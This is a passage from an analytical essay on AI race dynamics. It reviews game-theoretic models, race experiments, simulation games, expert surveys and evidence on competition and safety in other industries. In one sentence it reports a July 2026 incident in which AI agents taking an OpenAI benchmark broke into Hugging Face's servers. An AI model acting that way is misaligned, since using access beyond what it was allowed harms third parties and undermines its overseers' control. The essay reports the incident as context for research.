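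Carlsmith considers two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. One of them thinks the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds the system first and 60 per cent if its competitor does. If it expects the competitor to rush, it has a strong reason to rush too, because finishing first would mean a lower risk and a better world if people survive. But if neither rushes, the risk might be only 10 per cent. Rushing alone would then add 40 percentage points to the risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit of leading.

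Whether it does depends on how the country values the worlds in which people survive. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on these. Suppose that a world it leads is worth 1, a world its rival leads is worth 0.5, a world they shape together is worth 0.75, and extinction is worth 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The country's expected values are then:

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
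|---|---|---|
| Country goes slow | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt, in which the country does best by copying its rival. It should go slow if it thinks its rival is more than 46 per cent likely to go slow too.

Now suppose that the country places no value on a world led by its rival and values the shared world at 0.5. Going slow together is then worth 0.45, but rushing alone is still worth 0.50. The extinction risks are unchanged, but the game is now a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared world is always worth the average of the other two, the change happens when a world led by the rival is worth less than about a ninth of a world led by the country itself. People who disagree about which game this is may therefore agree about the danger of AI but disagree about how bad it would be to lose.

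*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, also rejects the usual comparison and includes a calculator where readers can enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. The reply to both essays is that a stag hunt can still end badly. If each government assumes the other will rush, both will rush, and each will believe it was right about the other. Carlsmith accepts this and argues that it is a reason to signal willingness to cooperate.

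He also describes cases in which neither game fits. If a country's rushing adds a separate risk on top of its rival's, going slow may be the better choice even against a rival that rushes. A government that doesn't believe in the danger, however, will rush whatever others do, and it wouldn't want an agreement for everyone to slow down. The example itself also has a problem, because both countries may believe they are the safer developer, and at least one of them must be wrong.

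### Deploying now or waiting to learn

A developer that waits may learn how to make the technology safe, a benefit that most race models leave out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, includes it. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in every period. Each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can no longer cause a disaster.

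Surprisingly, making the technology safer can increase the total risk in the draft's model. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both immediately use the most powerful version they have.

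Under the draft's parameters, if engineers reduce the danger of each use from 22 to 16 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent. Making a technology slightly safer may therefore remove the main reason to wait. A larger improvement, to a 3 per cent chance of disaster, would make the technology safer overall than the original version. But most researchers expect partial progress on alignment in the near future, which falls in the range where the overall risk could rise.

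Stafford and colleagues also find that an uneven race can be more dangerous than a close one. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and the danger comes when it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version because this is its only chance of winning, and the risk falls if it draws level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, by contrast, a larger lead always makes the winner safer.

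In the standard economic theory of investment, people should delay an irreversible decision when they are very uncertain about it. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are instead accelerating AI development while acknowledging that it could be catastrophic. He explains this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early because it fears the other will move first.

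### The number of firms and the price of computing power

A government that wants a slower race might try to reduce the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports this idea with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Firms expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

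In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained why firms don't leave the race. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. I find this one of the more convincing explanations of why companies build something they describe as a threat to humanity, although it doesn't show that their leaders think this way.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reached the opposite result about the number of competitors. In its model, danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but additional ones make everyone less reckless. All players are equally reckless in equilibrium, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of recklessness are possible. Whether more companies mean more danger therefore depends on how the modeller sets up the contest.

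Governments might also influence an AI race by taxing or restricting computing power, or compute. In a model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Using more compute for safety makes a disaster less likely, and using more for performance improves performance. The returns depend on an exponent a for safety and an exponent b for performance. Better performance also makes safety harder to achieve, and the parameter θ sets the strength of this effect, which is a form of the alignment tax.

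If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(a − θb). When θ is greater than a/b, this factor is less than 1 for any increase in spending, so extra compute makes the system more dangerous and a higher price for compute makes it safer. For example, if a and b are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles all its spending lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 per cent. If θ is 0.5, doubling raises those odds by 19 per cent, and a tax on compute would make a disaster more likely.

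Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar reversal that depends on the number of firms. Extra resources for each firm can improve safety when there are few firms. Jensen and colleagues show that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as a government wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by making the race closer, even if it goes to a developer somewhat more safety-conscious than the others.

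### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Developers might hurry even without rivals, since earlier profits are worth more and a company doesn't bear all the harm it could cause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives from rivalry. He models three labs going through a takeoff that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs race. It would last 69 months if they all had to follow the same level of research effort, chosen to give the best result for the three labs together.

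If each correction loop takes 12 months, as in the earlier example, this is the difference between one opportunity for correction and five. The difference may matter even more because progress in the model accelerates. The racing labs take about 15 months to get halfway and 3 months to finish, and three quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months.

Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the reduction in hazard that makes it accept another month of delay. Impatience alone would set the hurdle at 0.25 per cent a month. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, which triples the hurdle to 0.75 per cent. But the hurdle has to be 8.3 per cent for labs to race as fast as the model assumes, so competition for commercial leadership must account for the rest.

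The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent when the labs race and about 4 per cent under the common rule. If Gan removes the contest first and leaves the shared hazard, over 90 per cent of the difference disappears. The order of removal matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard also reacts three times as strongly to the contest. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the difference when removed first and 44 per cent on average.

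These percentages are less informative than they look. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusts the strength of competition until the labs choose to spend half their compute on research. Competition therefore accounts for whatever part of the assumed speed the other motives don't explain. We can infer from this how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not that it is that strong. When the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the numbers fit.

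The policy results depend less on the exact figures. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral commitments because, in their model, rivals respond to a credible one by becoming more careful. Gan also finds that if every lab had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the risk from racing would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. Audits of safety work, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, do not change the incentive to speed up.

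In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none of them could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases come late and leave out a lot, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### Where corrections would enter

Almost none of these models includes a failure that people survive and learn from. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the first disaster ends the race. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states learn as time passes, but not from accidents. The models can therefore support the premise that rivals put cautious developers at a disadvantage, but they can't show how many corrections developers would complete, or whether a frightening near miss would lead them to stop racing and pace themselves.

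Another weak point is Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that g, the speed of safety progress, stays the same whatever the firms do. If the best tool for alignment research is the latest AI model, pausing capabilities would also slow safety progress, and pacing would be less useful than the model suggests. But if racing firms take researchers and compute away from safety, as in the argument from competition, g would fall during a race, and the model would underestimate the danger.

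Finally, the competitors in most of these models know the hazard. In the worked example, two firms that both know it is 0.10 have good reason to pace. But if one of them believes it is 0.03, it expects racing to be worth 12.5 times its current profit instead of 10, and it will race. Its rival then has to decide how to respond. Nobody has measured the hazard of advanced AI to within a factor of three, so firms could reasonably disagree by that much.

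## Race experiments, simulation games and expert surveys

Formal models of AI races assume that competitors identify and choose the option that benefits them most. Real people may keep taking precautions even when that makes them lose the race, or take risks that don't benefit them. Researchers can't run laboratory experiments on the heads of AI companies, but they have paid members of the public to take part in a simplified race, observed policy specialists simulating one, and asked experts how dangerous they think competition is.

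### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired paid participants online and told each of them to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points in that round, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

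Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback at the end of the race, which wipes out everything they earned in it. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If the maximum is 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

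The table shows what these rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column gives the share of participants' choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Expected points if both always choose Safe | Expected points if both always choose Unsafe | Expected points from one Unsafe move against a rival who makes none | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
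| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so unsafe play isn't a mistake. When it is 90 per cent, two reckless players lose almost everything. But one Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never makes one, and even in the most dangerous version that move carries only a 10 per cent risk. The rival can restore the tie by copying the move in the next round, if there is one. It's hard for two players to stay safe when a single Unsafe move can win the whole prize.

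### What changed the players' choices

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported neither. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The second was that a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

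The researchers added the 10 per cent group after the first results differed from their model. This group did choose Unsafe more often, but 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference in choices is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and account for paired players influencing each other.

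The experiment's other findings, which come from 2,888 choices by 338 participants, are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed, so they are more likely to be due to chance. The regression coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the odds of an Unsafe choice. The last column of the next table converts them into the chance of an Unsafe choice for a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option.

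| Circumstance | Coefficient | Statistical significance | Chance of Unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has just chosen Unsafe and the player Safe | 0.607 | p = 0.002 | 65% |
| The player is one step further ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.296 | p = 0.048 | 43% |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | p between 0.05 and 0.1 | 55% |
| The maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | −0.191 | Not significant | 45% |

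The rival's last move matters most. Even this result is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient falls to 0.28 (p = 0.057), which would raise the chance from 50 to 57 per cent instead of 65. Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout, not from players responding to each other's moves.

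The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player one step behind has a 57 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, on the same scale. But most rounds did not follow mutual Safe play, because players chose Unsafe more than half the time. If a player has just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the summed coefficients imply that being ahead, rather than behind, makes another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. A simpler regression that averages over these situations finds no significant effect of race position.

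Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so comparing leaders with laggards partly means comparing bold people with cautious ones. This could hide a fear of falling behind. Giving some players a random head start would separate the effect of position from that of boldness.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model with four simple strategies to interpret the results. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the model's only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so that neither ever chooses Unsafe. In this case, the participants were more reckless than the model predicts and chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, although the model fits their choices better when it allows for a lot of random behaviour.

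### From two players to real companies

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone more reckless than they would have been alone. Also, nothing went wrong before the race ended, so players never faced the choice that matters most in the argument about AI, whether to stop and repair a small failure.

The risk was also private, since a reckless winner could lose only their own earnings, while a catastrophe caused by advanced AI would harm careful developers too. It's unclear how sharing the risk would change behaviour. Players might see less point in being careful, much as the firms in Dziuda's account see no point in leaving the race. But some people willing to risk their own £2 might refuse to risk a stranger's.

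Companies also differ from these players in having lawyers, customers and safety staff, and in taking longer than the two minutes that participants had for each decision. These differences might make companies more careful, but they also have far more than £2 to gain. The experiment shows that many people take risks in a race even when mutual restraint would leave both sides much better off, but it doesn't give a rate of recklessness that applies to OpenAI or Google.

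Researchers have also used language models as participants, which cost less than people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), several models played similar races and differed in how they responded to risk, to opponents and to their own position. Presenting the same game in a different but equivalent way could change how a model played later. These results are also exploratory, and they are a reason not to treat simulated companies as stand-ins for human ones.

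### Acting out the race

Simulation games have better-informed players and much looser rules. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn, a team invents up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, some of them on safety. It can keep its plans secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and the game moves towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

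Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In at least 10 of them, most players worked in AI development or governance. AI companies arranged four of the 43 games for their own people.

In the games, companies almost always race when all research is public. They talk to governments about safety but often neglect it internally. Several teams tend to reach the most advanced AI on the final turn. Governments usually have to impose agreements to slow down, and teams often break the agreements they draft in a hurry near the end. Games that end well almost always involve coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

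The game also contains something close to a correction loop, in which new AI applications cause harms, called "concerns", that players can act to reduce. In most games this cycle repeats several times, but the companies still advance faster than governments can respond. Sometimes a government takes strong action on safety early and then turns to other goals.

The game's results are weak evidence that competition uses up the time for corrections, because the game's design favors that outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies race ahead and cause concerns unless governments act early. The limit of two policy actions per turn also prevents a government from dealing with everything at once.

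The rules also make the ending more dangerous. The game usually ends with a dice roll, even when the teams keep an agreement perfectly. Each team that builds the most advanced AI rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause disaster. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, three teams finishing together would avoid disaster only 51 per cent of the time.

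The players' dishonesty is more informative, because the rules permit secret research but don't require anyone to promise restraint and then cheat. But players may cheat because they think real companies would. The organisers found most groups by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where worry about AI is common. People who already expect companies to race will probably play them that way.

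The records are also limited. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game and wrote the paper, drew the lessons from memory, client reports and forms covering 17 of the 43 games. They describe most outcomes as happening "often" or "almost always" instead of counting them. They also left out games that used a "policy tree" of governance options, which they introduced in 2023. Comparing the two versions could show whether companies race less when governments have more options.

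Players in a game can still make moves that a two-company model leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, races often split the teams into national blocs, and the losing bloc uses military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The facilitators became much more worried about such a war after running the games. Their experience is a reason to study the possibility, but it is little evidence of how likely such a war is.

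*Thumb on the scale* (2026) shows how much can depend on a game's judge. It uses a game about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rival labs are one of the game's seven roles. Because the purpose is to test AI systems as judges, the players follow a fixed script and never react to one another.

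The judge sets the difficulty of each action and a bonus or penalty, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides the result. Each point changes the chance of success by 5 percentage points, so a judge who is generous by four points can turn a 40 per cent chance into 60 per cent. Each of the exercise's four published findings came from a single event in the game, so a different judge or roll might have produced different findings.

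### What experts expect

Surveys avoid the problem of invented rules by asking for opinions directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers.

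One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the survey defined as developers or states racing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems." This definition assumes that competition makes AI less safe. The survey asked experts how much harm they expected, but not whether that assumption was true.

The experts rated the expected severity of harm from competition at 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks for the highest of the 24 risks. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the average expert saw a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would lead to catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Humanity could recover from many events of that size, so the figure is not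 an estimate of the chance of irreversible failure.

The experts were fairly hopeful about reducing this risk. If organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the estimate for competition fell by more than half, to 7 per cent. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, a proportionally smaller drop. But the survey didn't specify the efforts, so the experts may have pictured different things, from a few voluntary standards to binding international rules.

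The experts behind this average disagreed a lot. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, and 68 did so for competition. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, but this describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinions. If all 68 answered, this interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, some experts must have answered far above the average and many well below it.

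The experts' written comments show where they disagreed. One expected firms to release models even when they knew serious harm was probable, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. Another thought the industry could do "very easy things" to calm the race, such as having developers jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another. This expert argued that no developer wants an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to turn the public against the whole industry, but was less sure the plan would work between countries. A third gave higher ratings after reading other people's comments, because they had come to think that competition lay behind many of the other severe risks.

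If that is right, the estimates for different risks overlap, and adding them would count some disasters twice. The published comments can't show which view was more common, because the researchers picked them to illustrate different kinds of reasoning.

The panel may also lean towards concern. Its members specialise in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters. When each of the 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common choices. Only nine respondents said they worked for a frontier AI company, so nearly everyone on the panel was judging the pressures inside those companies from outside.

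## Statistical studies of competition and safety in other industries

Experts and game players can only guess how much care AI developers give up under competition, but researchers who study older industries can compare thousands of finished products made under more and less pressure. Competition makes people careless in some industries and safer in others, depending largely on who notices poor quality and who bears the consequences.

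### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Whoever works out a protein's structure first gets most of the credit. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, and *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to test whether competition lowers the quality of research.

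Nobody records how much competition a scientist fears, so Hill and Stein used each structure's predicted citations as a proxy, because proteins with high predicted citations should attract more rivals. They made the predictions using only facts available beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. The main analysis covers about 16,000 newly solved structures from university and industry laboratories and compares proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations.

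Teams working on the important proteins were more likely to be in a race with another team (about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent). They finished two and a half months sooner, on work that usually took 1.8 years, and their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

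To test whether important proteins are harder to solve, Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, and the estimate shrank by only about a tenth. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 per cent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 per cent of everyone else's. The quality of their structures fell less as the proteins became more important, which is hard to explain if the decline in quality is caused by important proteins being more difficult. In a survey of scientists from several fields, Hill and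 Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought they had more competition chose to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

Even the important proteins were usually not in a recorded race. A rise of four percentage points in races seems too small to explain such a large drop in average quality, so most of the effect probably comes from fear of rivals who never appeared. The penalty for losing a race is also small. Hill and Stein's earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. So rivalry can reduce care without the single all-or-nothing prize in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

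Other scientists eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. This nearly always took a new experiment, typically costing $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. But correction did work, because everyone can see in the archive which structures are poor, and a poor structure doesn't stop anyone from making a better one.

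### Drug reviews near a deadline

Deadlines can also create time pressure. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency in return aims to review 90 per cent of new drugs by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it was late.

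*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) shows that the deadlines changed the timing of the agency's decisions. A priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law, approvals did not peak in the sixth month.

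It is much less certain whether the deadlines also made drugs more dangerous. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The FDA then found mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates were 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline and 5 per cent of the 226 others.

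The corrected difference is still large, but the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few misclassified warnings could change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted his team had missed four or five, and said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" of its own.

The 2011 paper extended the analysis to drugs approved up to 2007 and controlled for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they cleaned the data and added those explanations, the link between approval just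 before a deadline and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Nardinelli was an FDA economist when the dispute began, so he had a reason to defend the agency, just as Carpenter had a reason to defend his finding. But the criticism about alternative explanations is serious. If the evidence for a drug is ambiguous, reviewers will probably take longer to decide, and the drug may also be more likely to cause problems later. Those problems could then seem to result from the deadline even if nobody hurried.

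*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) partly avoids this difficulty by using dates unrelated to any particular drug. Regulators approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 per cent of approvals fell in December, more than twice the 8.5 per cent expected from an even spread. Drugs approved in these periods later caused more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most.

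Reviewers still choose which files to finish before a holiday, so the comparison isn't perfect. The study also contradicts Carpenter's explanation, since Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* reports that the researchers found the legal deadlines did not cause the rise in adverse effects. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that hurried approvals are worse, but only weak evidence that the 1992 law caused the harm.

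A drug regulator has no competitor, so these studies are about haste in general. They matter for AI if developers set release dates based on what rivals are about to do and then have to fit safety testing into the time left.

### When the customer wants a lenient test

Many US states require cars to pass an emissions test and leave the testing to private garages. The driver pays the garage and wants the car to pass, but the pollution harms other people too. Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities and found that garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. These garages were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

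Places with many garages may also have newer or cleaner cars, which would raise the pass rate without any misconduct, but this doesn't explain the lost customers as easily. If drivers leave a garage because it is strict, a garage with several rivals nearby has more to lose by being honest. Bennett and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where garages can't compete freely on price, because leniency is then one of the few ways to attract customers. They also cite theoretical work in which a monopoly produces less corruption than two competing firms.

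The closest equivalent in AI would be a market for safety auditors. If developers could choose and pay the companies that test their models, an auditor that failed a model might lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. More auditors would then mean weaker audits, unless someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

### Where competition makes firms safer

Other evidence favours competition. A study summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), a Columbia Law School site, found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. The researchers conclude that competition deters corporate misconduct and suggest that governments could promote it for that reason. Firms with more competitors may do different kinds of work, which could account for some of the difference. Injuries are also unusually visible failures, because the employer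 loses a worker at once and may have to pay compensation.

Research on English hospitals found a similar result. In the 2000s, the government fixed the price of each treatment and let patients choose where to have it, so hospitals couldn't compete on price. Economists found that deaths after heart attacks then fell faster in areas where hospitals had more rivals. People having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital, so their death rate is only a sign of the hospital's general quality.

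Regulation limited price competition among both the hospitals and the garages, but competition improved quality at the hospitals and made the garages' tests less accurate. The obvious difference is that patients want to survive their operations, whereas drivers want a certificate and have little reason to care whether the test was accurate.

Profitability may also affect safety more than the number of rivals does. In a 1990 study, Nancy Rose found that less profitable US airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers. If lower profits cause more accidents, competition endangers passengers mainly when it leaves an airline with too little money for safety. A profitable AI company with many rivals might then take more precautions than a struggling company with few.

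### Whether the usual incentives cover a catastrophe

Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by selling increasingly dangerous drugs. The most plausible explanation, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, all then at OpenAI), is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures, because customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages and regulators set minimum standards. The paper argues that each of these incentives is weaker for AI. They are weaker still when the harm is rare, delayed and borne by everyone.

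Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Buyers can't inspect a complex AI model any more than passengers can inspect an aircraft's software, so they have to judge it by its record. Records reveal frequent faults but not small risks of catastrophe. Suppose a careful company's model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless company's has a 1 per cent chance. After five years, the careful company has a 99.5 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 95 per cent chance. Customers would learn almost nothing by comparing their records, even though one model is ten times as dangerous.

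Even well-informed customers would ignore some of the harm, because part of it falls on other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it.

Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives them a reason to spend only a twentieth of what the risk would justify on prevention. If the harm came ten years later and the owners discounted future losses at 10 per cent a year, their expected loss would be equivalent to less than $2 billion today. Insurance could raise the limit, though Askell and colleagues doubt that insurers could cover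 the largest losses either. Lawsuits would also be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Regulation is the most promising of these incentives because a government can block a product before it hurts anyone. It also doesn't depend on customers caring about outsiders or on the company surviving to pay damages. But the regulator has to know which products are dangerous, and Askell and colleagues note that even developers struggle to predict how their models will fail. Regulators of frontier AI also have far fewer cases to learn from than the FDA does, and even with 314 approved drugs in the corrected data, researchers couldn't agree on whether the FDA's deadlines were doing harm. Askell and colleagues also worry that companies could move to a country with looser rules.

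Unlike pollution, a harm borne by everyone also hurts the company that causes it. Askell and colleagues count large shared losses among the conditions that make rivals more likely to cooperate on safety. But a shared loss gives a company little reason to be careful on its own, just as the firms in Dziuda's account stay in the race despite it.

A slow takeoff should give customers, courts and regulators more time to respond. Askell and colleagues mostly expect market forces and liability to fail if AI advances in a sudden leap, but they add in a footnote that this may also happen if progress is continuous but rapid. Rapid progress would give developers fewer chances to reward each other's restraint or punish cheating, which would weaken their reasons to cooperate. And if a lawsuit over a faulty model takes four years, the verdict will come too late to affect the many models released in the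 meantime.

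## Investigations of engineering disasters under commercial pressure

Statistics from other industries suggest that hurried work is often worse, but they rarely show what people knew at the time or why they went ahead. Accident investigators can often find out, because they can demand internal documents and question witnesses.

The table compares four cases: three airliners (the Comet, the 737 MAX and the 787) and the American space shuttle Challenger. The 787 provides a contrast because its maker fixed the problem before anyone died.

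| | Comet | Challenger | 737 MAX | 787 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | An aircraft broke up in good weather, January 1954 | A test showed a booster joint opening under pressure, September 1977 | First crash, October 2018 | A battery caught fire on a parked aircraft, January 2013 |
| Time until the disaster | 88 days | 8 years and 4 months | 132 days | No disaster |
| What people knew | Nobody could explain the break-up | Hot gas was damaging seals that the crew's lives depended on | Software could force the nose down because of one faulty sensor | Batteries could burn, for unknown reasons |
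| Possible correction | Keep the fleet on the ground and test a whole cabin | Stop flying and redesign the joint | Ground the fleet until the software was safe | Ground the fleet and contain the fire |
| What prevented it | Trust in a misleading test | Growing tolerance of damage, and a crowded schedule | Trust that pilots would cope | Nothing |

### The Comet

De Havilland, a British manufacturer, built only military aircraft during the Second World War. Afterwards it decided that another conventional airliner would not be good enough and designed a jet, the Comet, which it hoped would put it ahead of its competitors. In May 1952 the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and its cabin had to hold about 50 per cent more pressure than usual.

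Each flight stretches a pressurised cabin and then lets it relax, and enough repetitions can crack the metal, a process called fatigue. In 1953 de Havilland tested a section of cabin for fatigue by pressurising it repeatedly, and it cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the company found the result reassuring.

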